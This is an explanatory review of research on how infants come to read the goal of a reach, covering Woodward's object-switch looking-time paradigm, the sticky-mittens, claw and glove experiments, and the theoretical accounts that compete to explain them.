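# How infants read the goal of a reach, and whether it depends on their own experience of reaching

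## The question and how it is tested in infants

During their first year, infants start to respond to other people's actions as directed at goals, and not only as movements. Psychologists have studied this mostly through reaching. An adult who sees a woman reach out and grasp a toy bear will say that she took the bear. The same event can also be described physically, as an arm moving a certain distance to the left at a certain angle. Researchers try to establish which description is closer to how an infant understands the scene, from what age, and what part learning plays.

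In experiments that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants of about six months responded to a hand's reach as a reach for one particular toy, but did not do so when a mechanical claw closed on the toy instead. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, normally don't respond to the hand in this way. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds a little over three minutes with "sticky mittens", whose Velcro palms let them pick up toys by touching them. Afterward, these infants responded to the hand as the older infants had. This suggests that infants understand a reach because they have made one, but infants also respond to some non-human agents as though these had goals. As Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) point out in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*,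 infants can have no first-hand experience of acting as such agents do.

### The object-switch test

Much of this evidence comes from one procedure, Woodward's object-switch test. *Is Agency Skin Deep?* (Guajardo and Woodward, 2004) describes one version in detail. The infant sat about 76 centimetres from a small stage with black cloth at the back and sides. A white teddy bear and a multicoloured ball stood on two pedestals, about 25 centimetres apart. An arm in a red sleeve came in from the side and grasped one of the toys, and the infant saw nothing else of the person. Kiraly (2003) notes that in this kind of display the hand then stays still on the toy for as long as the infant keeps looking, so the experimenters are timing attention to an outcome more than to a movement. Timing began when the hand touched the toy. The trial ended when the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row,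 or after 120 seconds. A screen then hid the stage, and the next trial showed the same reach to the same toy in the same place.

Infants look less and less at an event they see repeatedly. This decline is called habituation, and experimenters use it to decide when to begin the test. Guajardo and Woodward used a computer to average each infant's looking time over the first three trials whose looking times totaled at least 12 seconds. The computer ended the habituation phase once looking time had fallen below half that average on each of three trials in a row. Infants who had not met this criterion after 14 trials went on to the test anyway, as 7 of the 64 infants in the first study did.

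The experimenters then swapped the two toys behind the screen. On the next trial no hand appeared, which gave the infant a chance to take in the new arrangement. Six test trials followed, alternating between two events. On new-object trials the arm reached to the same side of the stage as before, and so closed on the other toy. On new-side trials it reached to the other side, for the same toy as before. (Sommerville and colleagues call these events "new goal" and "new path".)

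During habituation, roughly half of the infants saw the hand reach for the bear, and the rest saw it reach for the ball. The experimenters varied the side of the reach and the order of the test events in the same way, so a preference for the bear or for the left side of the stage could not by itself produce a difference across the group. The observer who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage. A second observer timed it from videotape, and the two sets of times correlated at .96.

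Infants seem more likely to encode the goal of a reach if, during habituation, there is a second toy that the hand could have taken and did not. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* cites several studies in which a hand first grasped a toy that stood alone. When infants later saw the hand choose between that toy and a new one, they typically looked no longer at a reach for the new toy than at a reach for the old one. According to the paper, seeing a hand grasp a lone toy is often not enough for infants to encode which object was the goal.

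Researchers take longer looking on new-object trials as a sign that infants have registered the goal of the reach. Before the swap, the hand always went both to the left and to the bear. After the swap, a reach can repeat only one of these. An infant who had registered the reach as a movement should find the new-side trial more novel, because the arm takes a new path, whereas an infant who had registered it as a reach for the bear should find the new-object trial more novel, even though the arm repeats its old path. Habituated infants tend to look longer at whatever is newer to them, so the type of trial they look at longer indicates which feature of the reach carried more weight. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, call longer looking at the new goal the "Woodward-effect".

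A simpler explanation is that a hand resting on a bear may draw the infant's eye to the bear, or that the infant may learn that the two go together. Woodward (2009), in *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions*, rejects this kind of explanation because infants do not show the effect when the moving thing is hard to recognise as an agent, or when a person's action on the toy is ambiguous. Contact alone should have produced the effect in those cases too. The claw result is therefore both the control that makes the hand result interesting and a finding that any theory of the hand result has to explain.

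### One infant's looking times

The figures below are invented. They follow Guajardo and Woodward's rule and are about the same size as those from the seven-month-olds in their study who watched a bare hand.

| Phase | What the infant sees | Looking time on each trial, in seconds (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation, trials 1 to 3 | Hand grasps the bear on the left | 22, 17, 12 |
| Habituation, trials 4 to 9 | The same event | 13, 7, 10, 8, 6, 5 |
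| After the swap | Ball on the left, bear on the right, no hand | 9 |
| Test, new object | Hand grasps the ball on the left | 11, 9, 7 |
| Test, new side | Hand grasps the bear on the right | 7, 6, 5 |

The first three trials average 17 seconds, which sets the criterion at 8.5 seconds. Trial 5 falls below it, but trial 6 does not, so the count starts again. Trials 7, 8 and 9 are all below the criterion, so habituation ends. In the test, this infant looks for an average of 9 seconds when the hand takes the ball and 6 seconds when it takes the bear. Six seconds is about how long she was looking at the end of habituation, so her attention has hardly recovered even though the arm has moved along a new path to a new place.

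A three-second difference in one infant proves very little, since she may have been fussy or distracted on a trial or two. Researchers therefore compare groups. The 16 seven-month-olds who saw the bare hand averaged 8.7 seconds on new-object trials and 6.1 on new-side trials. The size of the gap is not enough to show that infants respond differently to the two events, because looking times differ so much between ages and procedures. When Sommerville and colleagues tested 16 three-month-olds without any training, the infants averaged 53.9 and 47.1 seconds. This gap is wider, but individual infants varied so much that chance could easily have produced it, and the researchers concluded that the infants had looked equally at both events.

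### What looking time can and cannot show

A reliable difference in looking time between the two test events shows that infants, as a group, told the events apart, and that something they remembered from habituation led them to look longer at one. Identifying what they remembered requires further argument, usually based on control conditions.

Critics have long doubted that argument. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, describe two main complaints: that small samples can lead researchers to over-interpret noise, and that infants may be responding to a change in shape, brightness or motion rather than to a broken expectation. Their pooled analysis of 76 studies found that visual novelty and unexpectedness each lengthen looking, by similar amounts. The second complaint therefore does not invalidate the method,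 though it could still apply to any single experiment with weak controls.

Why infants look longer is also "hotly debated", according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. The paper notes that infants may have expectations about agents and objects, or may react to features of the display, and that longer looking might reflect an urge to explore as well as the detection of a surprise. Surprise might also appear in other bodily responses, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* found no clear domain-general effect in the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months.

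Infants do not always prefer what is new. In an influential model by Hunter and Ames, infants who have not finished taking something in may prefer to keep looking at it, and turn to something new only later. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of this model, lists age, familiarity and the complexity of the stimulus as the factors that should determine which preference infants show. This is a good reason to use a habituation criterion instead of a fixed number of trials, because the criterion times the test according to each infant's own decline in looking. It is less of a safeguard for infants who reach the limit of 14 trials without meeting it.

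Two further limits apply to almost all of this research. First, a positive result doesn't show whether the infant thinks the person wants one toy or is avoiding the other. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that if a hand has always gone to the bear and never to the ball, both interpretations would produce the same looking times. Second, a null result doesn't show why infants looked equally. They may have registered nothing about the goal, noticed the object and the path equally, or, once the toys had moved, forgotten which one the hand had taken. Three-month-olds' failure in the standard test and older infants' failure with the claw are both null results, so neither shows on its own that the infants were unable to see a goal.

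Some of the evidence does not depend on how long infants look. Woodward describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds watched an adult reach for one of two toys and then could take one themselves. They tended to take the toy that the adult had reached for. When the adult had instead done something ambiguous to the toy, the infants chose at random. Here too, the infants' behaviour depended on the kind of action and not just on which toy it had drawn attention to.

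### Encoding a goal and attributing one

The object-switch test provides evidence of goal encoding, meaning that an infant registers an action in terms of its object or outcome. Goal encoding requires no idea of mental states, since an infant could expect the hand to go to the bear without supposing that the person wants anything. Goal attribution is the stronger claim that the infant takes the agent to have a goal. Robson and Kuhlmeier, however, use "goal attribution" for any expectation or prediction about the target and nature of someone's action, which is closer to goal encoding as defined here.

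Evidence that infants tie a goal to a particular person would support the stronger claim. If they had learned only that reaches in this room end at the bear, a second person's reach for the ball should be as novel to them as the first person's. Woodward reports that infants do not carry a goal over from one person to another in this way, unless the action is conventional, such as using a word. Evidence that infants can distinguish the goal from the object the hand touches would also support the claim. According to Woodward, by nine to twelve months, infants who see a woman act on a box with a toy inside treat the toy as her goal, and they connect a person with an object she is only looking at. Woodward concludes that infants of this age understand intentions as belonging to individuals and as distinct from any particular movement, though she doubts that they understand other minds in all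 the ways adults do.

That conclusion may be right for infants near the end of their first year, but it does not automatically apply to three-month-olds, with or without mittens. At that age, a preference for the new-object trials is evidence only of encoding.

### When infants learn to reach

To test whether infants learn about reaching from their own reaching, researchers need to know when reaching develops. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) gives a timeline, though individual infants differ a good deal. Newborns slowly extend an arm towards things in front of them, but their eye-hand coordination is poor. Shortly before real reaching begins, infants stare hard at an object they seem to want and move their mouths and heads towards it. The first clear goal-directed reaches usually appear between four and six months. At about seven to eight months, infants begin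 to adjust the opening and angle of the hand to fit an object before they touch it.

Other authors give somewhat different dates, largely because they count different things. Corbetta and Fagard (2017), in *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, date the first attempts to three to five months. *The development of trunk control and its relation to reaching in infancy* reports that the attempts that begin at three months mostly fail, and that infants typically manage to grasp at about four months. *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face* reports that before then the hand often arrives as a fist. *Different Evolutionary Origins for the Reach and the Grasp* uses "reach" only for a movement that brings a single hand to a visual target, and dates it to about five months. A three-month-old in these experiments is therefore "prereaching"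 in the sense that she cannot yet get hold of things, although she has been waving and swiping at them for weeks.

Infants can reach for a glowing target in the dark as soon as they begin to reach, even though they can't see their own hand. According to *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object*, this suggests that they guide the arm mainly by how it feels. But they can only see another person's reach, so anyone who holds that infants understand other people's reaches through their own has to explain how they match what they feel to what they see.

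Infants begin to pass the object-switch test at about five months, close to when they begin to grasp things, and Woodward gives this kind of coincidence as one reason for suspecting a link between the two. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because infants' brains mature over the same months, and a five-month-old has also had two months longer than a three-month-old to watch other people's hands. The mittens experiment is so important because it separates practice from age. However, Woo et al. (2023) argue in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can work out what a reach is for without ever having reached for things themselves. The question is whether infants see a goal in an action because it is like something they can do themselves, or because it has features that any agent could show, such as moving without a push or taking the shortest way round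 an obstacle.

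## Hands, rods and claws in looking-time experiments

In the first of Woodward's 1998 experiments, some nine-month-olds watched a person's arm come in from the side of the stage and grasp a toy, while others watched a rod about the size of the arm come in and touch the toy. After the toys changed places, the infants who had watched the hand looked longer at new-object trials than at new-side trials, but those who had watched the rod did not. In a second experiment, five-month-olds who watched the hand showed a similar but weaker pattern.

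This result was open to two obvious doubts. First, a hand that closes round a toy hides part of it, so the infants may have noticed only that the toy looked different. Woodward's third experiment gave evidence against this explanation. Second, a hand takes hold of a toy, whereas a rod only touches it, so for the fourth experiment Woodward used a mechanical claw with digits that closed on the toy. Six-month-olds responded to the hand as the nine-month-olds had, but they did not show this pattern with the claw. Guajardo and Woodward summarise the series as showing that infants of five to six months encoded the goal when they watched a person, but not when they watched rods, arm-shaped occluders or claws.

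The claw moved to the toy and closed on it, but in most other ways it was unlike a hand. Six-month-olds see hands all day and have probably never seen a mechanical claw. They have also recently begun to grasp things with their own hands. Hands have skin, bend in characteristic ways and belong to people, who move about on their own and usually do something with the things they pick up. Any of these differences could matter, and only some involve the infant's own body.

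Two of the differences, self-propelled movement and an effect on the toy, were not visible on the stage. The arm and the claw both came into view already moving, so infants could not see whether either had started by itself, and the toy stayed where it was after both grasps. If either difference explains why infants responded differently to the hand, they must have used what they already knew about hands.

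### Changing the hand

In *Infants' ability to distinguish between purposeful and nonpurposeful behaviors*, Woodward (1999) showed some infants an actor grasping a toy and others the same actor letting her hand drop so that the back of it rested on the toy. Neither six-month-olds nor nine-month-olds showed any sign of encoding a goal when the back of the hand touched the toy. Both groups saw the same person's bare hand touch a toy, so infants must need more than that to encode a goal. Robson and Kuhlmeier list similar findings in infants' toy choices, eye movements and brain activity.

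Woodward and her colleagues later took results like this to mean that infants first understand a few familiar actions, such as grasping, and gradually add others. But a hand that flops onto a bear and lies there also looks accidental, or at least pointless, so infants may have been right to see no goal in it. The back-of-hand display is a good control for the grasp but a poor test of familiarity, because the movement is both unfamiliar and useless.

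Guajardo and Woodward instead had the actor grasp the toy in the normal way while wearing a metallic gold glove, so that none of her skin was visible. Some theorists had proposed that infants recognise agents purely by how they move, and the gloved hand moved in the same way as the bare hand. Guajardo and Woodward point out that adults also use surface appearance, as when they recognise a snake lying still across a path as an animal. In two further studies, the researchers gave infants more evidence that the gloved hand belonged to a person.

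| What the infants saw | Age | Number of infants | New-object trials (seconds) | New-side trials (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 7 months | 16 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Bare hand | 12 months | 16 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Gloved hand | 7 months | 16 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Gloved hand | 12 months | 16 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Gloved hand, after playing with the gloved actor | 7 months | 20 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Gloved hand, after playing with the gloved actor | 12 months | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
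| Gloved hand, with the actor in view | 7 months | 20 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Gloved hand, with the actor in view | 9 months | 20 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Gloved hand, with the actor in view | 12 months | 20 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

When infants could see only the gloved hand and arm, they had no reliable preference at either age. The glove does not seem to have distracted or upset them, since they looked for about as long overall as the infants who saw a bare hand. The difference between glove and bare hand was reliable with the two ages pooled. The seven-month-olds' preference with the bare hand fell just short of statistical significance until the researchers left out one infant who had not habituated.

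Five minutes of play with the gloved actor beforehand made no difference to the infants as a group. The researchers then separately analyzed 11 infants who had looked at the gloves for longer than most and had looked back and forth more often between the gloves and the actor's face. These infants averaged 7.5 seconds on new-object trials and 4.8 on new-side trials, while the other 24 whom the researchers could classify showed no preference. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the difference within the group of 11 was only a trend and infants who study an actor closely may also differ from other infants in other ways.

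In the last study the actor sat behind the toys, visible from the waist up. She made eye contact with the infant, said "Hi, look!" and looked at the toy as she grasped it. The nine- and twelve-month-olds now encoded the goal of the gloved reach. The seven-month-olds as a group did not, although the seven girls among them did. Seeing the actor's body, her gaze or both may have helped the older infants, but the study's design does not separate their effects.

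A gloved hand makes the same grasp that an infant would make, so the glove should not have mattered if infants only had to match the movement to one of their own, or only had to notice that a living thing was making it. Apparently they also have to recognise whose hand it is, or at least that it belongs to someone.

### When the action changes something

In Woodward's displays, the hand or claw reached the toy and then stopped. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, argue that this is unlike most actions infants see, because people usually reach for things to do something with them. They repeated the back-of-hand experiment with one change. After touching the toy, the hand pushed it to another spot on the stage. Psychologists use the term "action effect" for a visible or audible change that an action produces in its object.

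The researchers tested 16 infants at each of six, eight and ten months. Twelve of the eight-month-olds and 14 of the ten-month-olds looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy than when it pushed the original toy from its new position. On the first test trial of each kind, the ten-month-olds looked for an average of 5.2 seconds when the hand pushed the other toy and 2.8 seconds when it pushed the original. Only seven of the six-month-olds looked longer at the push of the other toy, about the number expected by chance. So from about eight months, infants can encode the goal of an unfamiliar hand movement if the movement accomplishes something.

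The choice of toys may explain the younger infants' result. One looked like a Rubik's cube and the other like a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but they were similar in size, colour and surface. Király and colleagues suggest that six-month-olds could not tell which was which after the screen had hidden the swap. Jovanovic, Király and colleagues (2007), in *The role of effects for infants' perception of action goals*, used toys that were easier to tell apart, and six-month-olds encoded the goal of both a grasp and a back-of-hand movement when these had an effect on the toy.

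Woodward suggested to Király and colleagues that the infants may simply have been surprised to see the second toy move, because only the first had moved during habituation. If so, it should not matter what moves the toy. But when a claw grasped the toy and carried it to a new place, six-month-olds still did not look longer at the event with the other toy. This result answers Woodward's objection fairly well, and it also counts against the idea that effects just make infants pay more attention. But it is another null result, and the infants might have ignored the toy's movement because they were busy looking at the claw.

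An effect helps with the back of a hand but not with a claw. Király and colleagues argue that infants can learn from an effect what the goal of an action might be, but must first have some reason to think that the thing can pursue goals. One such reason is equifinal variation, which means reaching the same end by different paths as circumstances change. The claw did exactly the same thing on every trial. The researchers compare it to a dripping tap that gradually fills a sink, where hardly anyone would say that the drops are trying to fill it. Infants have already seen hands adapt to many situations, so they don't need to see this again in the experiment.

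This argument also gives a different explanation of Woodward's original result. Infants have often seen people pick things up and carry them somewhere. When a hand repeatedly grasps the bear and then stays still, they may be waiting for the bear to move. The new-side trial shows them the hand and the bear together in another place, as they expected, so they look at it less. Király and colleagues reject the view that infants can understand only familiar actions, but they agree with Woodward that grasping is special because six-month-olds have seen and done a lot of it.

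### A claw with a person behind it

Adults readily see that somebody is using a claw to get a toy, without thinking that the claw itself wants anything. Hofer, in *Infant action understanding in the first year of life*, suggests that infants may likewise see the claw as a tool that a person operates. In a 2005 study with Hauf and Aschersleben, she tested older infants than Woodward had. Information about the claw's effects helped 12-month-olds encode its goal, but did not help nine-month-olds. Nine-month-olds did encode the goal after seeing that a person was holding the claw. The six-month-olds who failed to encode a claw's goal in the earlier experiments had not seen anyone holding the claw, so their failure does not show how infants of that age would respond to a claw they knew was a tool.

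It may also matter whether infants know what the claw is for. After finding a toy several times in one place, infants often keep searching there even though they have just seen someone hide it in another. *Infants' understanding of actions performed by mechanical devices* (2011) reports experiments on whether watching somebody else's actions could lead infants into the same error. When claws performed the actions, nine-month-olds' errors stayed at chance level, even if the infants had already met the experimenter and the claws. A significant proportion of infants made the error only after they had learned what the claws did.

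Knowing this may not be enough for younger infants. Gerson and Woodward (2012), in *A Claw is Like My Hand*, tested three groups of 20 seven-month-olds and measured which toy they chose instead of how long they looked. In the first group, the experimenter used a claw to pass each infant 12 toys. About 87 percent of the time, the infant reached for the toy while the claw held it, so hand and claw were directed at the same thing. The second group spent about 20 seconds with the claw as it opened and closed, with no toy present. The third group watched the experimenter use the claw to move each toy across the table.

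In the test, the experimenter placed two toys on a tray, looked at one of them and grasped it with the claw, without lifting it. She then let go and pushed the tray across to the infant. She did this six times, with a new pair of toys each time. Only the infants who had reached for toys held by the claw tended to choose the same toy as the experimenter. All three groups could see her holding the claw, and the third group had seen what it could do, but neither was enough to produce this preference.

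A further control group learned to associate the claw with the toys without reaching for them at the same time, and these infants did not follow the experimenter's choice either. Gerson and Woodward found that ten-month-olds benefited more from reaching for the toy themselves than from watching someone else's hand and the claw come together on it. These results support a role for the infants' own actions, but the infants never operated the claw. They seem to have extended what they knew about their own grasp to something that hardly resembles a hand. If so, infants can discover a likeness between another agent's action and their own even when the agent's appearance does not make it obvious.

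### What infants encode about the goal

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants' representations of others' goals*, separated a hand's approach to one object from its avoidance of another. One object stayed on the stage throughout, while the other changed on every trial. One group of 16 seven-month-olds always saw the hand pick up and shake the constant object, such as a rubber duck. Another 16 always saw it take the new object instead.

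Fourteen infants in the first group looked longer when the hand took the other object instead of its usual one. On the first pair of test trials, the group looked about eight seconds longer at this event than at another reach for the usual object. In the second group, only four infants looked longer when the hand took the object it had always avoided, and fourteen-month-olds did no better. When the objects moved by themselves, with no hand in sight, seven-month-olds did look longer when a previously motionless object began to move, so the failure with avoidance was not because infants cannot remember which object has stayed still.

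The usual description of the object-switch test, that infants register what the hand goes to, therefore seems correct. They do not seem to register what it leaves alone, at least when they have no other evidence of avoidance. They might still recognise avoidance if a person pulled her hand away or looked disgusted. According to *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, infants also do not typically treat a reach towards an empty space as goal-directed, even when they see it repeatedly.

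It is less clear how precisely infants identify the object. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, point out that a man reaching for a toothbrush at his own sink wants that particular one, while a man in a shop will take any toothbrush of the right type. They showed 12-month-olds a woman who reached for either a doll or a truck. In the ordinary version of the test, the researchers swapped the positions of the two toys, and infants looked longer when she reached for the toy she had not chosen before. In the next experiment, they also replaced both toys during the swap, so that an infant who had seen a black female doll and an orange dump truck now saw a white male doll and a red tow truck. Infants still looked longer when the woman switched from dolls to trucks or from trucks to dolls.

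When the choice was between two trucks or between two dolls, however, infants looked equally long at both reaches, even though another experiment showed that they could tell these toys apart. Information about where each toy was and how it had moved, which much younger infants use to keep track of individual objects, made no difference. Apparently 12-month-olds expected the woman to keep reaching for a doll or a truck, without expecting a particular one. They may have been thinking in terms of kinds of object, or they may have noticed only large differences, such as eyes and wheels.

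Researchers often describe an infant in the object-switch test as expecting the hand to go to "the bear", but the expectation may be less specific if Spaepen and Spelke's results apply to younger infants too. Their results are also another reason to interpret null results carefully, because infants who look equally long at two reaches may have encoded a goal that fits both toys.

### What the claw result does and doesn't support

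The claw result suggests that, at six months, seeing something repeatedly move to one toy and close on it is not enough to make infants encode the toy as a goal. As Gerson and Woodward (2009) also argue, this is evidence against the idea that infants merely associate the hand with the toy, provided that they paid as much attention to where the claw went as to where the hand went.

The result does not show which property of the hand made the difference, because the claw differed from it in so many ways. But in later studies, infants did not always do better with things that were more like their own hands. Twelve-month-olds encoded the goal of a claw when they had information about its effects, but not the goal of a gloved human hand that only held the toy, even though the gloved hand is much more like their own. These results come from different laboratories with different displays, so the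 comparison is loose, but it suggests that producing an effect can make up for not looking like a hand.

*The Impact of Action Effects on Infants' Predictive Gaze Shifts* cites looking-time research in which six-month-olds ascribed a goal to a claw, but needed more agency cues (signs that something is an agent) than nine- or twelve-month-olds. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, infants' responses to a claw depended on whether they had earlier seen it help or hinder an agent. Infants in Woodward's study had no such information about the claw. Her comparison also could not separate the effects of infants' own grasping from those of watching other people grasp. Separating them would require testing infants who have seen many reaches but have not yet managed one themselves.

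## Competing accounts and what each one predicts

The claw experiments left open what an infant needs before she treats a movement as aimed at something. Psychologists have given four main answers. She may need to have made a similar movement herself, to see that the movement is an efficient way of bringing something about, to recognise that the thing moving is an agent, or just to have seen how such movements usually end.

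### Why an action does not reveal its goal

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe finding the goal of an action as an inverse problem, in which the observer has to reason back from what she sees to one of many possible causes. Somebody who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring looks the same in each case. Vision involves the same kind of problem, because many arrangements of objects would cast the same image on the eye. The visual system copes partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is usually true outdoors but can be false in a room with lamps. Csibra and Gergely argue that any method of finding goals also depends on an assumption, and fails where the assumption is false.

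In Woodward's object-switch test, every reach before the swap goes both to the bear and to the left. *What do infants understand of others' action?* (Uithol and Paulus, 2014) points out that the object and the location are both possible targets, although researchers call only the object a "goal". An infant who expects the hand to go back to the left may therefore have found a different goal from the one the experimenters had in mind.

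### Understanding a reach by having made one

On the own-experience account, infants assume that other people are like themselves. In one version, motor simulation, an infant who sees a hand moving towards a bear uses her own motor system to test possible goals, without moving her arm, until she finds one that would make her move in the same way. She then attributes that goal to the other person. She can also predict an action from a goal by working out what she would do in the other person's place.

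Mirror neurons support this idea. These cells in the motor areas of monkeys' brains fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Gerson and Woodward (2009), in *Building Intentional Action Knowledge with One's Hands*, describe related research with adult dancers. Male dancers' motor areas responded to movements the men regularly performed, but not to movements that only women performed, even though the men had seen these many times. In adults, the response seems to depend on having made the movement, not just on having watched it.

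It is less clear that people use this response to find the goal. Csibra, in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, proposes that observers first interpret the action outside the motor system, which then reconstructs the movement to anticipate what comes next. If so, an infant's motor areas would become active because the infant had already encoded the goal.

Simulation also requires infants to match a movement they can see to one they have mostly felt. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" account explains how they might do this. Meltzoff, Williamson and Marshall (2013), in *Developmental Perspectives on Action Science*, propose that infants store their own acts and other people's in a common form that isn't tied to any one sense. Babies move their lips, tongues and hands even before birth, and so learn how each part feels when it moves. A tongue moves differently from a finger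 or an elbow, which could help an infant recognise the same kind of movement in someone else. Meltzoff (2007), in *'Like me'*, proposes that once infants recognise other people's acts as equivalent to their own, they come to interpret those people as having similar psychological states.

The main evidence for this common form is that newborns appear to copy facial gestures, although they can't see their own faces. In two studies by Meltzoff and Moore, the babies were 36 hours old on average, and the youngest was 42 minutes old. In another experiment, infants had a pacifier in their mouths while an adult made a gesture, then copied the gesture after the adult had stopped and removed the pacifier. Meltzoff and colleagues infer that infants compare their own movements with a memory of the adult's. They count more than two dozen replications of newborn imitation, but other researchers dispute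 the finding. Even if newborns do imitate, this shows only that they can match movements, because a baby can copy a protruding tongue without thinking that it is aimed at anything.

Gerson and Woodward's version requires less of the infant. As she learns to reach, she organises her arm movements around an object, and so comes to represent reaching as a relation between a hand and its object. She uses the same representation when she watches someone else reach, so she encodes the reach by its object and expects the next one to go to the same object. This is goal encoding rather than goal attribution. Gerson and Woodward point out that infants constantly see people grasp things, look at them and use tools, yet become sensitive to the goals of these actions at different points in the first year. They take this as a sign that watching is not enough, though infants might instead need to watch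 some actions for longer than others.

This knowledge may at first apply only to particular actions. Gerson and Woodward suggest that infants extend it by comparing cases, and cite a study of three-year-olds by Loewenstein and Gentner. The children saw a toy bone hidden in a model room, for example under the bed, and then had to find another bone in the corresponding place in a room with different-looking furniture. They generally failed, but generally succeeded if they had first seen two nearly identical rooms with the bones in matching places. Infants might similarly extend their knowledge from grasps by similar hands to grasps by things that look less like hands.

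This would explain why older infants sometimes encode the goals of unusual agents, but it also makes the account harder to test, because an infant who sees a goal in a claw's movement may have extended her knowledge of grasping to it, and one who doesn't may not have made the connection yet. Gerson and Woodward do predict that infants should find this easiest when they already know the familiar action well and the situation helps them see how it corresponds to the new one.

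### Whether infants understand their own goals

Woo et al. object to all of these versions, and credit the objection to Saxe and colleagues. If infants learn about other people's goals from their own, they must already understand their own. But if an infant gets only sensations of light, sound and movement from waving her arm, she would have to interpret that movement as aimed at something, which is the ability the account was supposed to explain.

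Gerson and Woodward argue that an infant must represent her goals at some level to act at all. To learn to reach for a toy, she has to keep it in mind as the target while she gradually gains control of her arm, and correct the movement when it goes wrong. On this view, the goal already guides her arm, so she doesn't discover it by observing her own reaches.

This reasonably answers the charge of circularity, but a goal can control an infant's arm without being available to her when she interprets someone else's actions. Mirror neurons, or Meltzoff's common form for seen and felt movements, would have to make it available. The answer is also less convincing for three-month-olds in sticky mittens, who may pick up their first toys by accident. Practice could teach them about goals in this way only if they started aiming for the toys within a few minutes.

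### Efficient means to an outcome

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra developed the teleological account, in which an infant can interpret an action without finding any likeness between herself and the agent. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes the infant as relating an action, a goal state and the constraints of the physical setting. In a reach for a bear, these are the movement of the arm, the hand's arrival at the bear, and the clear stage between the hand and the bear. Under the principle of rational action, or efficiency principle, which connects the three, an outcome explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to achieve that outcome in that setting.

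In an experiment the paper describes, infants watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. Once the rectangle was gone, they looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across. The principle explains this well, because reaching the large circle justified a jump only while the rectangle was in the way. An infant can also apply the principle to an unfinished action, by working out what outcome would make it worth the effort.

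*Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that one-year-olds can interpret actions without understanding minds, by relating the actions only to facts about the world, and that they later use the same principle to reason about what people believe and want. Csibra and Gergely defend the assumption that agents act efficiently by arguing that living things tend to conserve energy. They also acknowledge that an infant may draw the wrong conclusion if she doesn't know enough about what the agent can do or what is in its way. The account therefore leaves plenty for infants to learn, including from their own actions.

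The efficiency principle alone does not explain the claw result, since a claw that moves straight to a bear is also taking an efficient route. The account also needs the requirement that Király and colleagues added, which is that there must be some reason to think the claw can pursue goals. Efficiency also does not show whether a hand is going to the bear or to the left, since the same straight movement is the most efficient way to do both.

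### Agents and what they prefer

Yuyan Luo, Renée Baillargeon and their colleagues start with how infants identify an agent. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, argue that infants are born with a system for reasoning about agents. Infants treat something new as an agent if it seems to control its own actions, which it can show by responding purposefully to a change around it or by choosing between targets or routes. Moving without a push is not enough, and neither is repeating one fixed action. Their example is a ceiling fan, which does both but doesn't seem like an agent to an adult. Infants also learn cues, such as faces, fur and human shape, that let them recognise most agents straight away.

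Once an infant has identified an agent, she infers its mental states from what it does. In the object-switch test, she sees a person take the bear although the ball is also there, concludes that the person prefers the bear, and expects the person to act on this preference after the toys have swapped places. Baillargeon and colleagues call this expectation the consistency principle. They treat consistency and efficiency as two consequences of a general assumption that agents act rationally. Infants expect the agent to go for the toy it prefers even when this takes somewhat more effort.

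On this account infants do attribute goals, because they take the agent to have a preference. It readily explains why infants failed with the claw, since they saw no sign that anyone was controlling it. It can also explain why infants have difficulty with a gloved hand, if they rely on skin to recognise a hand.

The agent-detection and teleological accounts disagree about what infants expect when they haven't seen the agent choose between objects. Baillargeon and colleagues hold that if there is only one toy during habituation, infants can't tell whether the person likes it, and so have no expectation about what the person will do when a second toy appears. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* disagrees, on the grounds that new things appear all the time. Someone watching one person chase another through a crowd still expects the chase to continue, even without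 knowing what the pursuer thinks of everyone else. In the paper's experiments, nine-month-olds expected an agent to keep pursuing its original object when new ones appeared, provided that its earlier action had been an efficient way of reaching the outcome. This suggests that infants can sometimes attribute a goal after seeing an efficient action, even if they haven't seen a choice.

### Learned regularities

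A sceptic can explain much of this without supposing that infants ascribe goals. An infant may learn that certain movements regularly lead to certain results, expect the usual result when she sees the movement, and look longer when something else happens. Uithol and Paulus argue that what researchers call "action understanding" is a variety of association and prediction mechanisms, which generally do not lead the infant to attribute an intention to the person she is watching.

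Some of these associations may be between actions and their effects. A long-standing theory of movement control holds that people who repeatedly do something and see the result learn to link the two, so that thinking of the result prepares the movement. Some psychologists extend this to other people's actions, proposing that an infant who sees a movement recalls the result that has followed it before. Infants could learn such links by acting, by watching, or both. Gerson and Woodward accept that acting may help infants partly by giving them more examples to observe.

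Infants have had months to learn what hands do, but they have no such experience with claws. The claw result is therefore weaker evidence against associations built up over those months than against associations they might form during habituation.

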